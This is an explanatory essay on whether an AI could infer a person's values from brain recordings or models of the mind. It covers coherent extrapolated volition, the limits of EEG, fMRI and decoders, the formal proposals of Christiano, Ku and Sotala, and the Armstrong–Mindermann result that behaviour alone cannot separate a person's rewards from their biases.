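# Inferring a Person's Values from Brain Data or Models of the Mind: Feasibility, Privacy and Consent

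## The proposal to read a person's values from the mind

People who design AI systems have to give those systems some account of what humans want, usually based on what people say and choose. A more ambitious idea is to give the AI a recording of a person's brain, or a computer model of how that person thinks, and let it work out the person's values. Nobody has built a system that does this. The idea is at least two decades old and belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values.

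Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), made an early and explicit version of this proposal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he asked what an AI far more capable than any human would have to know to help someone. People lack "a little display built into the back of your neck" that shows what they really want, so the AI must infer it. The information it uses might include "a complete readout of your brain-state" or an approximate model of the mind. A procedure he called the dynamic would combine this with whatever else the AI knows about the world, do "something complicated", and produce an interpretation of what the person wants.

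He left the complicated part open. He thought ordinary programming could not do it and a generally intelligent AI would have to learn it. He also pointed out that the name does not guarantee what a program does, because someone could give the same label to a program that replaces the person with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

### Decision and volition

Yudkowsky explained the aim with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but his *volition*, meaning what he would want given better knowledge and reflection, is box B. *Extrapolation* means inferring that volition from facts about Fred's present mind. A helper who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A follows his instructions without helping him, because Fred asked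 for box A only to get the diamond.

This requires hardly any knowledge of Fred's brain. The helper needs to know that Fred wants the diamond, which Fred can say, and which box contains it, which can be learned by examining the boxes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the theory on a reference site about AI alignment, gives an everyday example that also requires little knowledge of the brain. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring lemonade because you expect that your friend would ask for it if they could see the shelves.

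Access to the mind starts to matter in Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who decides to kill a man named Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. An observer who could look inside Fred's mind would find that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The history of his mind would show that he wants Steve dead because he hates him, and that he made up the public-spirited reason afterwards. Fred's wish to be free of hatred will probably grow stronger over the years, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concluded that killing Steve is Fred's decision but not part of his volition.

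A single brain scan, however complete, would supply only some of the evidence for that verdict. It might show Fred's present beliefs and hopes, but an observer would need his memories or earlier recordings to learn where his wish to kill came from, and would have to forecast how he will grow over the coming years. To learn what he would think with less hatred, the observer would need a model of Fred that they could alter and run again, because the less hateful Fred doesn't exist to be scanned. Fred's hatred and his ideal of himself are both in his head, so the verdict also depends on how they are ranked, and Yudkowsky ranked the ideal higher.

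He did not think that repressed desires are a person's true ones. In a variant of the story, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously holds that murder is wrong. Killing Steve would not help that Fred either. An AI that found repressed desires and acted on them would therefore get volition badly wrong, even if it read the person's mind perfectly.

Arbital has a gentler example, in which the readout goes to the person. Someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes they are acting out of goodness of heart. A printout of all their emotions would show a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and the campaigner would change their mind on seeing it. Because the person does the revising, this avoids some of the trouble with the Fred and Steve example, where the observer does it for the person. The restated theory extrapolates a person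 in three directions: greater self-knowledge of this kind, more knowledge of facts, and more arguments considered. Brain data bears most directly on self-knowledge.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Extrapolations can go wrong or run out, and Yudkowsky proposed three quantities to track this. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

*Spread* is unpredictability. A person may have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that are random, unknown or impractical to compute. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone will not want the banana if they get it but will complain if they don't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are today. The person's actual decision has a distance of zero. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At a medium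 distance, the person would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious in hindsight, and Yudkowsky placed Fred's rejection of the murder there. At a long distance, the person's present self cannot understand the volition at all.

Better brain data would help with some of these problems more than others. It should shrink the part of the spread that comes from ignorance of the person, but not the part that comes from chance. Muddle belongs to the person, so a sharper recording would only show the contradiction more clearly. Arbital discusses somebody who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One of several suggested ways to help is to find out which slice they would enjoy most, "in terms of emotional intensity as measured in neurotransmitters", the chemicals that carry signals between brain cells. Another is to offer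 all three toppings at once and see what they take. One of the unhelpful responses is to serve pepperoni to a vegetarian because it would taste best. The option a person would enjoy most, even if measured precisely, can be one they object to.

When spread (unpredictability in what a person would want) and muddle (contradictions in it) grow too large, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to stop guessing and either call a programmer or shut down. He set a stricter limit for humans acting on a friend's behalf, who should go only as far as the friend would readily agree to, because people are too fond of meddling for others' good.

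### How much detail the extrapolation needs

Under the full proposal, the AI would extrapolate what every human would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. Readers asked how closely the AI would have to model each person, and Yudkowsky gave two different answers.

In reply to the first question in the essay's question-and-answer section, he envisioned a model of each individual mind, detailed enough to estimate what would happen if someone put new knowledge into that mind or let the person think for a year, and what opinions the person would hold after fifty years of growing up. He added that most of the fine detail might contribute only spread. In reply to the tenth question, he went much further and allowed that "extremely gross modeling from a tiny information base" might correctly predict some aspects of the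 result.

Yudkowsky's answers are consistent because he wanted the crude models to predict a short list of emergency measures on which nearly everyone's volition agrees. The prediction would be statistical. For example, it might give 99 percent confidence that between 78 and 82 percent of the population would, on perfect extrapolation, accept some proposition. Individual differences have little effect on such a figure, but they matter when the question is what one particular person values, so his concession about crude models does not show that they could read an individual's values. Yudkowsky also accepted that accuracy about individuals might be limited, because a sufficiently detailed simulation might itself be a person.

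By his own account, the essay became obsolete within two days. He had dated its contents to May 2004 and joked that they should last until late June. He then realised that he was confusing a starting procedure, for asking people what arrangement they want, with a design for a world to live in, so he demoted his rules on how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. He did not withdraw his account of volition or of the data it might start from, though he warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

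He kept the proposal, but its ambitions shrank. Arbital describes the scheme as far too hard for a first advanced AI, partly because phrases such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" are complicated and full of value judgments. The main problems listed on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, are that the scheme is difficult to build and that human values may not converge. Only the first problem applies to a single person's values.

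### The possible inputs, from statements to emulation

A person's statements and choices are the least detailed source of information about their values, and the one generally used. Researchers at Google annotated 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in, which can reduce a complicated commitment to a choice between two options. Preferences are also hard to infer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists among the known difficulties that they change and that behaviour is an unreliable guide to them. Still, a speaker can correct a misunderstanding, which a brain scanner doesn't allow.

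A *brain-state readout* is any recording of brain activity or structure used as data about a person, from a scalp sensor's output to a hypothetical complete scan. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, made the case for these readouts in a simple notation. Let B(t) be the activity of a person's brain over time, A(t) the person's observable actions, and B\*(t) the part of the brain activity that instruments capture. Voluntary actions originate in the brain, so A(t) is a projection of B(t) that omits much of it. The hope is that B\*(t) contains some of what A(t) omits.

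The brain data of interest for inferring values are *value signals*, activity that rises and falls with how much a person wants an option. Some of this activity is automatic, so it might reflect wishes that people cannot put into words or that they misreport. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment of his own to support it. Recordings surely contain things that behaviour does not, but those things could be noise, passing appetite or the effort of lying still, and someone would still have to identify which parts reflect values.

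A *mind model* is a computer model meant to predict what one particular person would think, say or choose. It can answer questions that nobody has put to the person. This is useful for extrapolation, which asks about situations the person has never met, such as what Fred would want if he had less hatred or had lived fifty more years. For other purposes a mind model may add little, because a lifetime of words and deeds arguably already displays someone's values, and looking inside would show only how the brain produces them.

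*Brain emulation* is the most detailed input, a mind model that reproduces the workings of a brain closely enough to behave as it would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, which matches outputs without reproducing their causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The same weakness affects any attempt to extrapolate values from a simulation, such as asking the model a moral question that the diarist never wrote about.

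This order is rough. A mind model built from interviews may contain no brain data, and a brain scan may give no information about what the person would choose next year. Research proposals also mix the levels. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) catalogue plans that range from adjusting AI systems with brain recordings, through inferring the brain's own reward functions (rules that score outcomes by how good they are), to detailed simulations of whole brains. They describe many of these plans as embryonic and warn that a naive copy of a human mind would keep its biases and its capacity for violence, which is why Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate people.

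### What the instruments record

Most of the human evidence comes from three kinds of measurement. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses a large magnet to track blood oxygen, which changes when nearby neurons become active. Implanted electrodes sit in the brain. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Method | What it records | Detail in space | Detail in time | Main constraints |
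|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage from large populations of neurons | About 1 cm at best, covering millions of neurons | 250 to more than 1,000 samples a second | Mostly the outer layers of the brain; a blink can be 10 to 100 times larger than the brain signal |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen, an indirect sign of activity | Usually a few millimetres; tens of thousands of neurons even at 1 mm³ | One image every 1 to 3 seconds, but the blood response takes about 10 seconds | The person must lie still in a scanner |
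| Implanted electrodes | Electrical pulses of single neurons | Individual cells close to the electrode | Milliseconds | Surgery; a tiny part of the brain |

fMRI is so slow that more than 20 spoken words can influence a single image. Implants avoid this problem but record only a tiny fraction of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. The Utah array, a grid of 96 electrodes that has worked in some patients for years, typically picks out well under 150 neurons. Neuropixels, a newer probe that surgeons have inserted during operations, has recorded up to about 100 at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. *Statistical Opportunities in Neuroimaging* (2026) describes the main methods as complementary, and laboratories do combine them, but no combination comes near a complete readout. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the trade-off between resolution and coverage fundamental, and expect that recording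 every neuron in a living human brain will never be possible. Mapping the brain's wiring down to single connections faces no such barrier in principle, but the process destroys the brain, so it can only be done after death.

Brain recordings are also hard to interpret. They are noisy and differ from one person to the next, and as Donoso acknowledges, activity in a region does not by itself identify the mental process behind it. Regions that respond to value, for example, lie in a network that also processes novelty, effort and how much something stands out.

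Researchers deal with much of this by training a *decoder*, a program that translates recorded brain activity into something else, such as a choice, a word, an image or a feeling. *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method. The researchers pooled eight datasets in which 84 volunteers looked at pictures during 498 hours of recording. A computer vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers summarising its content, and the decoder learned to predict that list from the brain activity. The researchers then tested the decoder on recordings they had kept out of training. In several datasets, they also removed from training every picture in the same category as a test picture, so that the decoder couldn't score well by recognising familiar categories.

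Simple decoders predicted the lists from single, unaveraged recordings, using similar amounts of data for each type of scanner. The correlation between predicted and true lists (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.238 for the strongest fMRI scanner, 0.075 to 0.126 for ordinary fMRI, 0.057 for magnetoencephalography (which senses the brain's magnetic fields), and 0.018 to 0.033 for EEG. More elaborate decoders did better. Accuracy rose with more data without reaching a plateau, but each further gain required multiplying the amount of data.

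The data also had to come from the person whose brain was being decoded. In the largest EEG dataset, going from 24 volunteers to 48 raised the score by 0.004, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while more hours from the same volunteer helped steadily. Banville and colleagues estimate that the best dataset, about 160 hours of scanning spread over four people, cost roughly $131,000. If decoding values is like decoding pictures in this respect, it would take many hours of recording from each person, and a scheme meant to cover all of humanity could not rely on a sample of volunteers.

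Values also differ from pictures because nobody knows the right answer to what a person would want on reflection, and more scanning does not fix this. In a picture experiment, the researcher knows the right answer because they chose the picture. The obvious substitutes for values are people's choices and ratings, but a decoder trained on those learns to predict decisions, so one trained on Fred at the moment he picks would predict "box A".

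## Formal proposals that start from a complete model of a brain

Yudkowsky did not specify the "complicated" procedure that would turn a readout of someone's brain into an account of what they want. Some later theorists tried to specify one. They set practical problems aside by assuming that an AI could have all the brain data it needed, and the two most formal proposals also assume a computer of unlimited power. The remaining task is to define a person's values precisely enough that a machine could in principle compute them.

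The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this approach *indirect normativity*. The entry *Indirect normativity* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value in ideal conditions. *Indirect decision theory* turns this into a formula, in which U(w) is how good a person would judge a possible world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI should choose the action a with the highest expected value of U(w), given that it does a. Nobody knows U for any actual person, so the proposal depends on what "idealised process of reflection" means.

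### Christiano's deliberating person

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed letting a copy of a real person do the reflecting. He wrote most of the essay while visiting Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and announced it on LessWrong in *formalizing value extrapolation*, where he answered readers' questions about how the proposal would work.

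The procedure begins with data D about one person, such as detailed brain scans or a record of everything they saw and typed while shut in a room with a computer. Many programs could reproduce D. The proposal defines the person, H, as the simplest of them:

H = the shortest program p such that p reproduces D.

Nobody has to understand the brain or carry out the search to write this definition. A definition can specify an exact answer that nobody has worked out, as "the 10^100th digit of pi" does.

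H then gets a computer, T, with unlimited speed and memory. T is also defined mathematically, for example as a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) or a version of Python that never runs out of memory. H can run any program on T and read the output. Christiano expected the person to start by making a very pleasant place to work and finding company, which might be copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed by simulating worlds like Earth. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the proposal's result as the value function this virtual human would eventually report.

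In the version Christiano defended on LessWrong, H's final output is a single number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. The calculation is fixed, but its result can depend on the AI's conduct because H can use T to simulate the AI and the world it acts in, see what the AI did, and set the number accordingly. An AI that understood this would expect a high number only if it acted in ways that H would approve of after long thought.

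The AI only has to reason about how the calculation would probably come out, without running it, as people do when they predict a friend's opinion. Christiano gave the example of torture. We can already guess that the calculation would assign a low number to torturing humans, so an AI that can reason as well as we can would know to avoid it.

This scheme uses the brain data to build a model of a person that can be asked questions. Nobody interprets the data, so the scheme needs no theory of how neurons represent values. If H were a copy of Fred, he would have to notice for himself that he hates Steve and decide what to make of it.

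Christiano did not recommend using the proposal. He wrote that it was not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI but was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal to meet a "not terrible" standard, meaning that an AI pursuing it without further restrictions would not obviously cause a disaster. On LessWrong he told readers that they "wouldn't want to run an AI" with these values. He thought the definition was useful because it was precise enough for people to raise concrete objections to it.

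### When the simplest program describes the universe

Christiano (2011) had already raised one serious objection himself in *Hazards for formal specifications*, which warned against defining a person as the shortest program that fits their behaviour. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the shortest program may describe the whole universe and then point to the person's location in it. That program would predict the person perfectly without describing them separately from the rest of the universe.

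This could happen because a program for the universe may be far shorter than a direct description of one brain. A brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so describing it directly would take 86 billion bits even at one bit per neuron. The basic laws of physics, as far as we know them, fit on a few pages, though starting conditions and a pointer to one person would add to that. Better scans would not help, because a correct program for the universe also reproduces every scan anybody could make.

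This matters because the proposal has to take H out of the actual world and connect H to T. For a program that models a brain, this fairly clearly means giving the program different inputs, but a program that models the universe has no separate person in it to receive them.

The same post describes a second hazard, manipulation. If a much more powerful agent were simulating the person and could alter their surroundings, it could control the result of the experiment without the person noticing. Christiano considered changes to the measure of simplicity that might fix individual problems, but none that seemed likely to solve them in general.

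### Ku's MetaEthical.AI

In MetaEthical.AI, a project released from 2019 onwards, June Ku wrote an ethical goal for an AI as computer code. The code takes as input a complete, low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. Because the input already marks which parts of the world are brains, Ku does not need to search for the shortest program to find the person. Ku usually imagines that an all-knowing oracle supplies the model, but thinks that whole brain emulations would probably be enough.

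The program first looks for a *decision algorithm* in each brain, meaning a description in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of cells and voltages. Three requirements govern the choice:

- The algorithm must match the brain's causal structure. Each state of the algorithm corresponds to some state of the brain, and the two must change in step for every possible input, including inputs the person never receives.
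- It should compress the person's behaviour, which means accounting for it as briefly as possible.
- It should be charitable. In philosophy, charity means interpreting people so that their beliefs hang together and their actions make sense in light of what they want.

Suppose Fred asks for box A. He may want the diamond and believe it is in box A, or he may want to avoid the diamond and be very bad at avoiding things. Behaviour alone is provably compatible with many such combinations of desires, beliefs and mistakes. Causal structure rules out some of them, because Fred's brain must contain something that works like the proposed belief. Ku then applies a principle of charity, which favours interpretations on which Fred is sensible. Ku assumes this principle rather than deriving it from the data, and a different one could give Fred different values.

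Next, the program works out what the algorithm's states refer to. The simplest states refer to their own occurrence, as when a sensation refers to itself happening now. Others are built from these using logic and causation, for example "whatever causes this sensation and that one". On this account, Fred's concept of a diamond would be a complicated description of whatever produces certain sights and touches. Without this step, an AI might take Fred's desire for a diamond to be about his own brain states and satisfy it by stimulating his brain.

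A reader of Ku's work doubted that the contents of a brain could settle this. The reader pointed out that the same thermostat switch can be connected to a heater or an air conditioner, and nobody can tell which temperature it "aims" for without following the wires. Ku replied that people differ from thermostats because they reason about the causes of their sensations, and this reasoning gives their thoughts content that can be found inside the brain. What the thoughts refer to still depends on the world, which is one reason the input includes the world.

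The third stage revises the preferences. People have *higher-order preferences* about what to value or how to decide, such as Fred's hope of becoming someone who hates nobody. Ku defines a brain's rational values as those it would reach by making better higher-order decisions, without unrelated distortions. Ku first tried to extract a person's standards and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for that. The current design simulates many possible continuations of the person and combines their values. It gives more weight to continuations that better satisfy the person's own higher-order standards. It gives less weight to those whose values changed because of noise, bias or mere association, which is meant to prevent the process from producing values that are no longer the person's own.

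Finally, a *social welfare function*, a rule for turning many people's rankings into one, combines everyone's rational values. In the early version, people ranked only outcomes, and a reader asked how the AI would choose between a middling outcome and a coin toss between the best and the worst. A ranking of outcomes doesn't determine that choice, and Ku agreed that people would have to rank gambles as well. The reader also noticed that merging two outcomes that everybody considers identical could change the compromise. Ku had assumed that someone would supply the right way of dividing the world into outcomes.

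Ku reported that about 42 percent of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, had automated tests. These tests can catch programming errors but can't show whether the definition correctly identifies what a person values, and no one has run the program on a brain.

### Sotala's definition of values

Neither proposal includes much detail on what a value is in an actual human brain. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to answer this question using psychology and the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies how an agent can learn from reward.

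He started from the view that preferences leave out too much. Economists treat a preference as a black box that turns a situation into a choice, which hides important internal conflicts. In one experiment, children pointed to either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they would receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed to the tray with five, so they received two. A model based only on their choices would represent them as preferring fewer treats.

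Reinforcement learning separates reward from value. A reward is what the agent gets now. The value of a state is the total reward it can expect from there on:

V(s) = the expected sum of future rewards, starting from state s and given how the agent will act.

A state can therefore have a high value without being rewarding, if it reliably leads to reward. An agent that learns well groups states that lead to similar rewards, even if they look different. Sotala pointed to a DeepMind AI that learned to play 49 Atari games. When it played Space Invaders, its internal representations of two screens were similar if the screens had similar values, whether or not they looked alike.

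Sotala suggested that human concepts work in a similar way. He defined human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function by carrying *affect*, a pleasant or unpleasant feeling that depends on context. Someone who often found comfort among friends might come to value friendship for its own sake, and would go on valuing it even if the comfort stopped.

If he is right, a researcher with full access to a brain should look for a map of the person's concepts and the feeling attached to each. The researcher could recognise this map by how the feelings behave. They should spread from one concept to its neighbours, as when a person who fears snakes avoids the zoo and then becomes anxious about any occasion when someone might suggest a visit. They should also change with the state of the body. Rats normally dislike intensely salty tastes, but rats deprived of salt want it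 even before they have tasted it in that condition. Finally, something the person values intrinsically should keep its feeling after the original reward has gone, whereas something merely useful should lose its appeal.

The researcher would also have to separate *liking* something from *wanting* it, because the two depend on different brain processes and an intervention can suppress one without the other. Sotala chose liking, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion, but he called this a preliminary conjecture. An earlier LessWrong post, *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, describes a theory that at least three systems in the brain compute "values" and pass them to a final stage that makes the choice. On reflection, people might reject the values that two of these systems produce. A value signal recorded at the final stage would mix all three.

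An AI using the definition would learn what a person finds rewarding, map their concepts, and use the map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it would estimate how rewarding the person would find living with it. If the person's values conflicted, the AI would model how they would reason through the conflict. Sotala noticed that the result could depend on the order in which the person considered their dilemmas, because an intuition they overrule in one may be weaker in the next.

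He found several gaps in his own theory. It was not specific enough to make new predictions, he had not considered the neuroscience in depth, and the theory did not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires. The last gap matters here because a person like Fred is the reason for wanting to look inside the mind.

### The three compared

| | Christiano | Ku | Sotala |
|---|---|---|---|
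| Input | Detailed recordings of one person | A causal model of the world and the adult brains in it | A person's sources of reward and the feelings attached to their concepts, by whatever means available |
| Computation assumed | Unlimited for the imagined person; the AI only reasons about the result | Unlimited | No stated amount, but enough to predict a person's reactions to unfamiliar situations |
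| What counts as a value | Whatever the person rewards after deliberating | What the brain's own higher-order standards would lead it to prefer | A concept that carries feeling because of its link to reward |
| Where human judgement enters | In choosing the person and the setting, then in everything the simulated person decides | In the rules for charity, distortion and combining people | In preferring liking to wanting, and in how to settle conflicts |

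### Would the idealised person still be the same person?

Readers of *formalizing value extrapolation* doubted that Christiano's deliberating person would stay sane. They worried that someone locked up for life to answer a moral question might grow resentful, become mentally ill after the first ten years, or give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and could make a good life there. He raised the further difficulty that the person would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation, which could change their views on how much hypothetical people matter.

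Other readers pointed out that unlimited power is a danger too. Small early decisions about the environment could shape all later ones, and somebody who can have any pleasure at will might never return to the question. It also seemed too hard for one person to organise a society of copies and keep its values from drifting over a very long time. Another problem was that, if human values are partly selfish, the simulated people may direct the AI to benefit themselves rather than the humans they were copied from.

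*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes a related problem, inspired by Christiano's proposal. Among all possible future worlds, some are terrible but satisfy every criterion an inspector has set. An unconstrained search would eventually find them, and even an inspector who looked closely would be fooled. H has enough computing power to run this kind of search.

Christiano later argued that the fragility of minds is less of a problem than it seems, because a slightly wrong model of a person makes bad predictions, and comparing them with observations quickly reveals the error. He also thought the model should be used only to specify human values indirectly, through instructions such as doing what people want and asking them when the time comes. His argument about detecting errors is convincing for those that show up in ordinary life, but much weaker for those that appear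 only after centuries in an environment that no recording covers.

Ku thought the problem with Christiano's emulations was that they simulate the whole person, biases included, and asked whether they would grow wiser or slowly be driven insane by their strange circumstances. MetaEthical.AI is designed to follow only the reasoning that a person's own standards endorse. A reader objected that what one person calls a bias, another may call a taste. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying higher-order standards. MetaEthical.AI reduces the problem but does not eliminate it because, as Ku conceded, the program must still simulate each continuation in some circumstance, and that circumstance will have its own influence.

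### Contested metaethics

MetaEthical.AI builds in a particular theory of what moral claims mean, and philosophers disagree about such theories. One reader preferred Christiano's design because it lets the person doing the thinking decide what moral claims mean. The same reader worried that people whose moral views come largely from competition for status might want to shield those views from further reflection. Ku replied that a person's conscious desires count for little unless the standards that person uses when reflecting support them. This protects the inferred values from passing fashions, but it also means the AI could overrule what someone sincerely says they want.

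Ku accepted that a fixed theory might be brittle. To address this, Ku proposed having the AI check whether the theory in its code matches what people mean by "ought", and ideally letting it correct the theory. That check would rely on Ku's account of meaning, which could also be mistaken.

Christiano's design is not neutral either, because someone has to decide whose brain to copy, at what age, and what the model may leave out. Leaving out hunger, for example, might make the modeled person think more calmly but also sympathize less with hungry people.

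### Unlimited computation and ordinary data

The assumption of unlimited computation is the easiest to attack, and both authors had an answer. Christiano answered that the AI need only reason about the result of the computation. A commenter on LessWrong tested this with a thought experiment that replaces the brain scans in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The definition still picks out the same person because it includes an unlimited search that recovers the scans, and we can still guess that this person would condemn torture. But the AI could not work that out from the definition. A weak AI might fail with raw scans in much the same way.

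The reply was that the AI could borrow the models humans already have of one another, or ask people. The commenter doubted that it could do either without first having a usable model of a human. Christiano later said that a basic concern about his 2012 definition was that an AI capable of acquiring power might not be able to reason about such an abstract goal.

When a reader suggested inferring preferences from all kinds of information about people instead of reading them from the brain, Ku said that this was compatible with MetaEthical.AI. A practical, scaled-down system would use rules of thumb to make its best guess from ordinary data, but it would still need an accurate concept of what it was guessing at. On this view, the complete brain model defines the right answer, and an AI could start looking for that answer in speech and behaviour. Nobody could directly measure how close the AI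 had come, because that would take the complete model and the unlimited computer.

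## Whether complete knowledge of a brain would settle what the person values

Even an AI with a complete model of a person's brain and unlimited computing power might be unable to tell what the person values. The main argument for this comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). Its theorem is about behaviour, and it assumes that the AI already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Armstrong later asked whether looking inside the brain would change the conclusion.

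### Planners and reward functions

Economists and computer scientists have long inferred what people want from what they do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and find that each assumes people act rationally, apart from disturbances that look random to an observer. Methods based on this assumption can work on a very large scale. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

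Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption, because human errors are often systematic. They describe a person in two parts. The *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how good it is. The *planner*, p, is the procedure, good or bad, that turns a reward function into behaviour, so it contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. If π stands for the person's behaviour in every situation, then

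p(R) = π.

The observer knows π and wants R. This is like knowing that two numbers add up to ten and having to say what the first one is. Take Fred, who asks for box A. At least three pairs of planner and reward function explain his request:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Fred |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the option with the highest reward | Box A scores 1, box B scores 0 | He wants box A |
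| Anti-rational: picks the option with the lowest reward | Box A scores −1, box B scores 0 | He wants to avoid box A and reliably defeats himself |
| Indifferent: asks for box A whatever the rewards are | Both boxes score 0 | He wants nothing and asks anyway |

The same construction works for a whole life. With a reward of 1 for whatever the person would do in each situation and 0 for everything else, a rational planner reproduces their behaviour exactly. The negative of a planner, −p, treats every reward as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, even when the original pair is the correct one. Since these explanations agree in every situation, no observation or experiment on the person's behaviour can distinguish between them.

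Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that would produce that behaviour whatever the rewards were. This is worse than the ambiguities researchers already knew about, such as the fact that doubling every reward doesn't change which outcomes are better. Here the candidate reward functions disagree completely, and an AI that doesn't know which one is right has no safe way to act. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem showing that, whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

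### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity, K, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue in two steps that the rule fails here, but only the first step is a proof.

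Start with the simplest pair that fits the person, whatever it is. Running its planner on its reward function produces π, which takes hardly any extra code. A few more lines turn π into any of the three strange explanations, for instance by adding "ignore the rewards and do this". So, for each of them,

K(strange pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c,

where c is small in any reasonable programming language. Reversing the signs of both parts also takes very little code, so the correct pair and its exact opposite are almost equally simple.

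Obvious repairs also fail. Preferring programs that are fast as well as short doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which runs as quickly as π itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because some situations can be explained in one strange way and the rest in another.

The second step is the claim that a *reasonable* pair, one that fits human judgments about what is rational, is much more complex than the strange ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A reasonable planner would have to include how strong this effect is in each person, and that it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Americans and Indians explain the same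 behaviour in systematically different ways, and individuals assess their own values differently when the questions come in a different order. Armstrong and Mindermann present this step as a conjecture, supported by mostly qualitative arguments.

Critics have concentrated on the conjecture. A reasonable pair could be complex even if there is no shorter way to produce the same behaviour. The shortest program for Fred's behaviour might well use his actual desires and planning habits. The argument also seems to prove too much, since the same approach yields a silly theory of physics that treats the entire history of the universe as its starting conditions and adds laws that do nothing. Armstrong replied that physicists try to predict events, which corresponds to finding π, whereas dividing π into desires and errors is an extra task. A critic answered that physicists also need a division, between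 laws and starting conditions, to work out what would have happened if things had been different.

This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it is much weaker against the reversed pair. A theory of physics with two cancelling minus signs predicts the same events as one without them, so adopting it does no harm. But an AI that took the reward function from a reversed pair would pursue the opposite of what the person wants, and the correct pair would be simpler by, at best, the few symbols it takes to write the minus signs.

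### Black boxes, white boxes and labels

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) spelled out the practical consequences. A reader, Steven Byrnes, asked whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. Armstrong answered by distinguishing three levels of access to a mind.

With *black-box* access, an observer can find out what the person would do in any situation. With *white-box* access, the observer can also find out what the parts of the mechanism are, what each computes and how they are connected. *Structured white-box* access adds labels that identify some parts as beliefs, others as preferences and others as the machinery that selects actions. A perfect brain scan or a brain emulation would give white-box access.

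Labelling the parts of a known mechanism brings back the original problem. One labelling marks off a modest region of the brain as "preferences", while another counts almost the whole brain as machinery for selecting actions and reduces "beliefs" and "preferences" to wires that pass signals along. The second labelling is the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler because nobody has to specify where one module stops and the next begins. Armstrong concluded that observation can reveal the mechanism, but the labels require *normative assumptions* about which parts of a person's behaviour or brain express values and which are errors. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. Examples include Ku's principle of charity and Sotala's decision to count liking, but not wanting without liking.

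Knowing the mechanism is still useful, as Armstrong and Mindermann show with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice decides to call, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his manner that he has the better hand. Both desires lead her to call, even though they are exact opposites in this situation.

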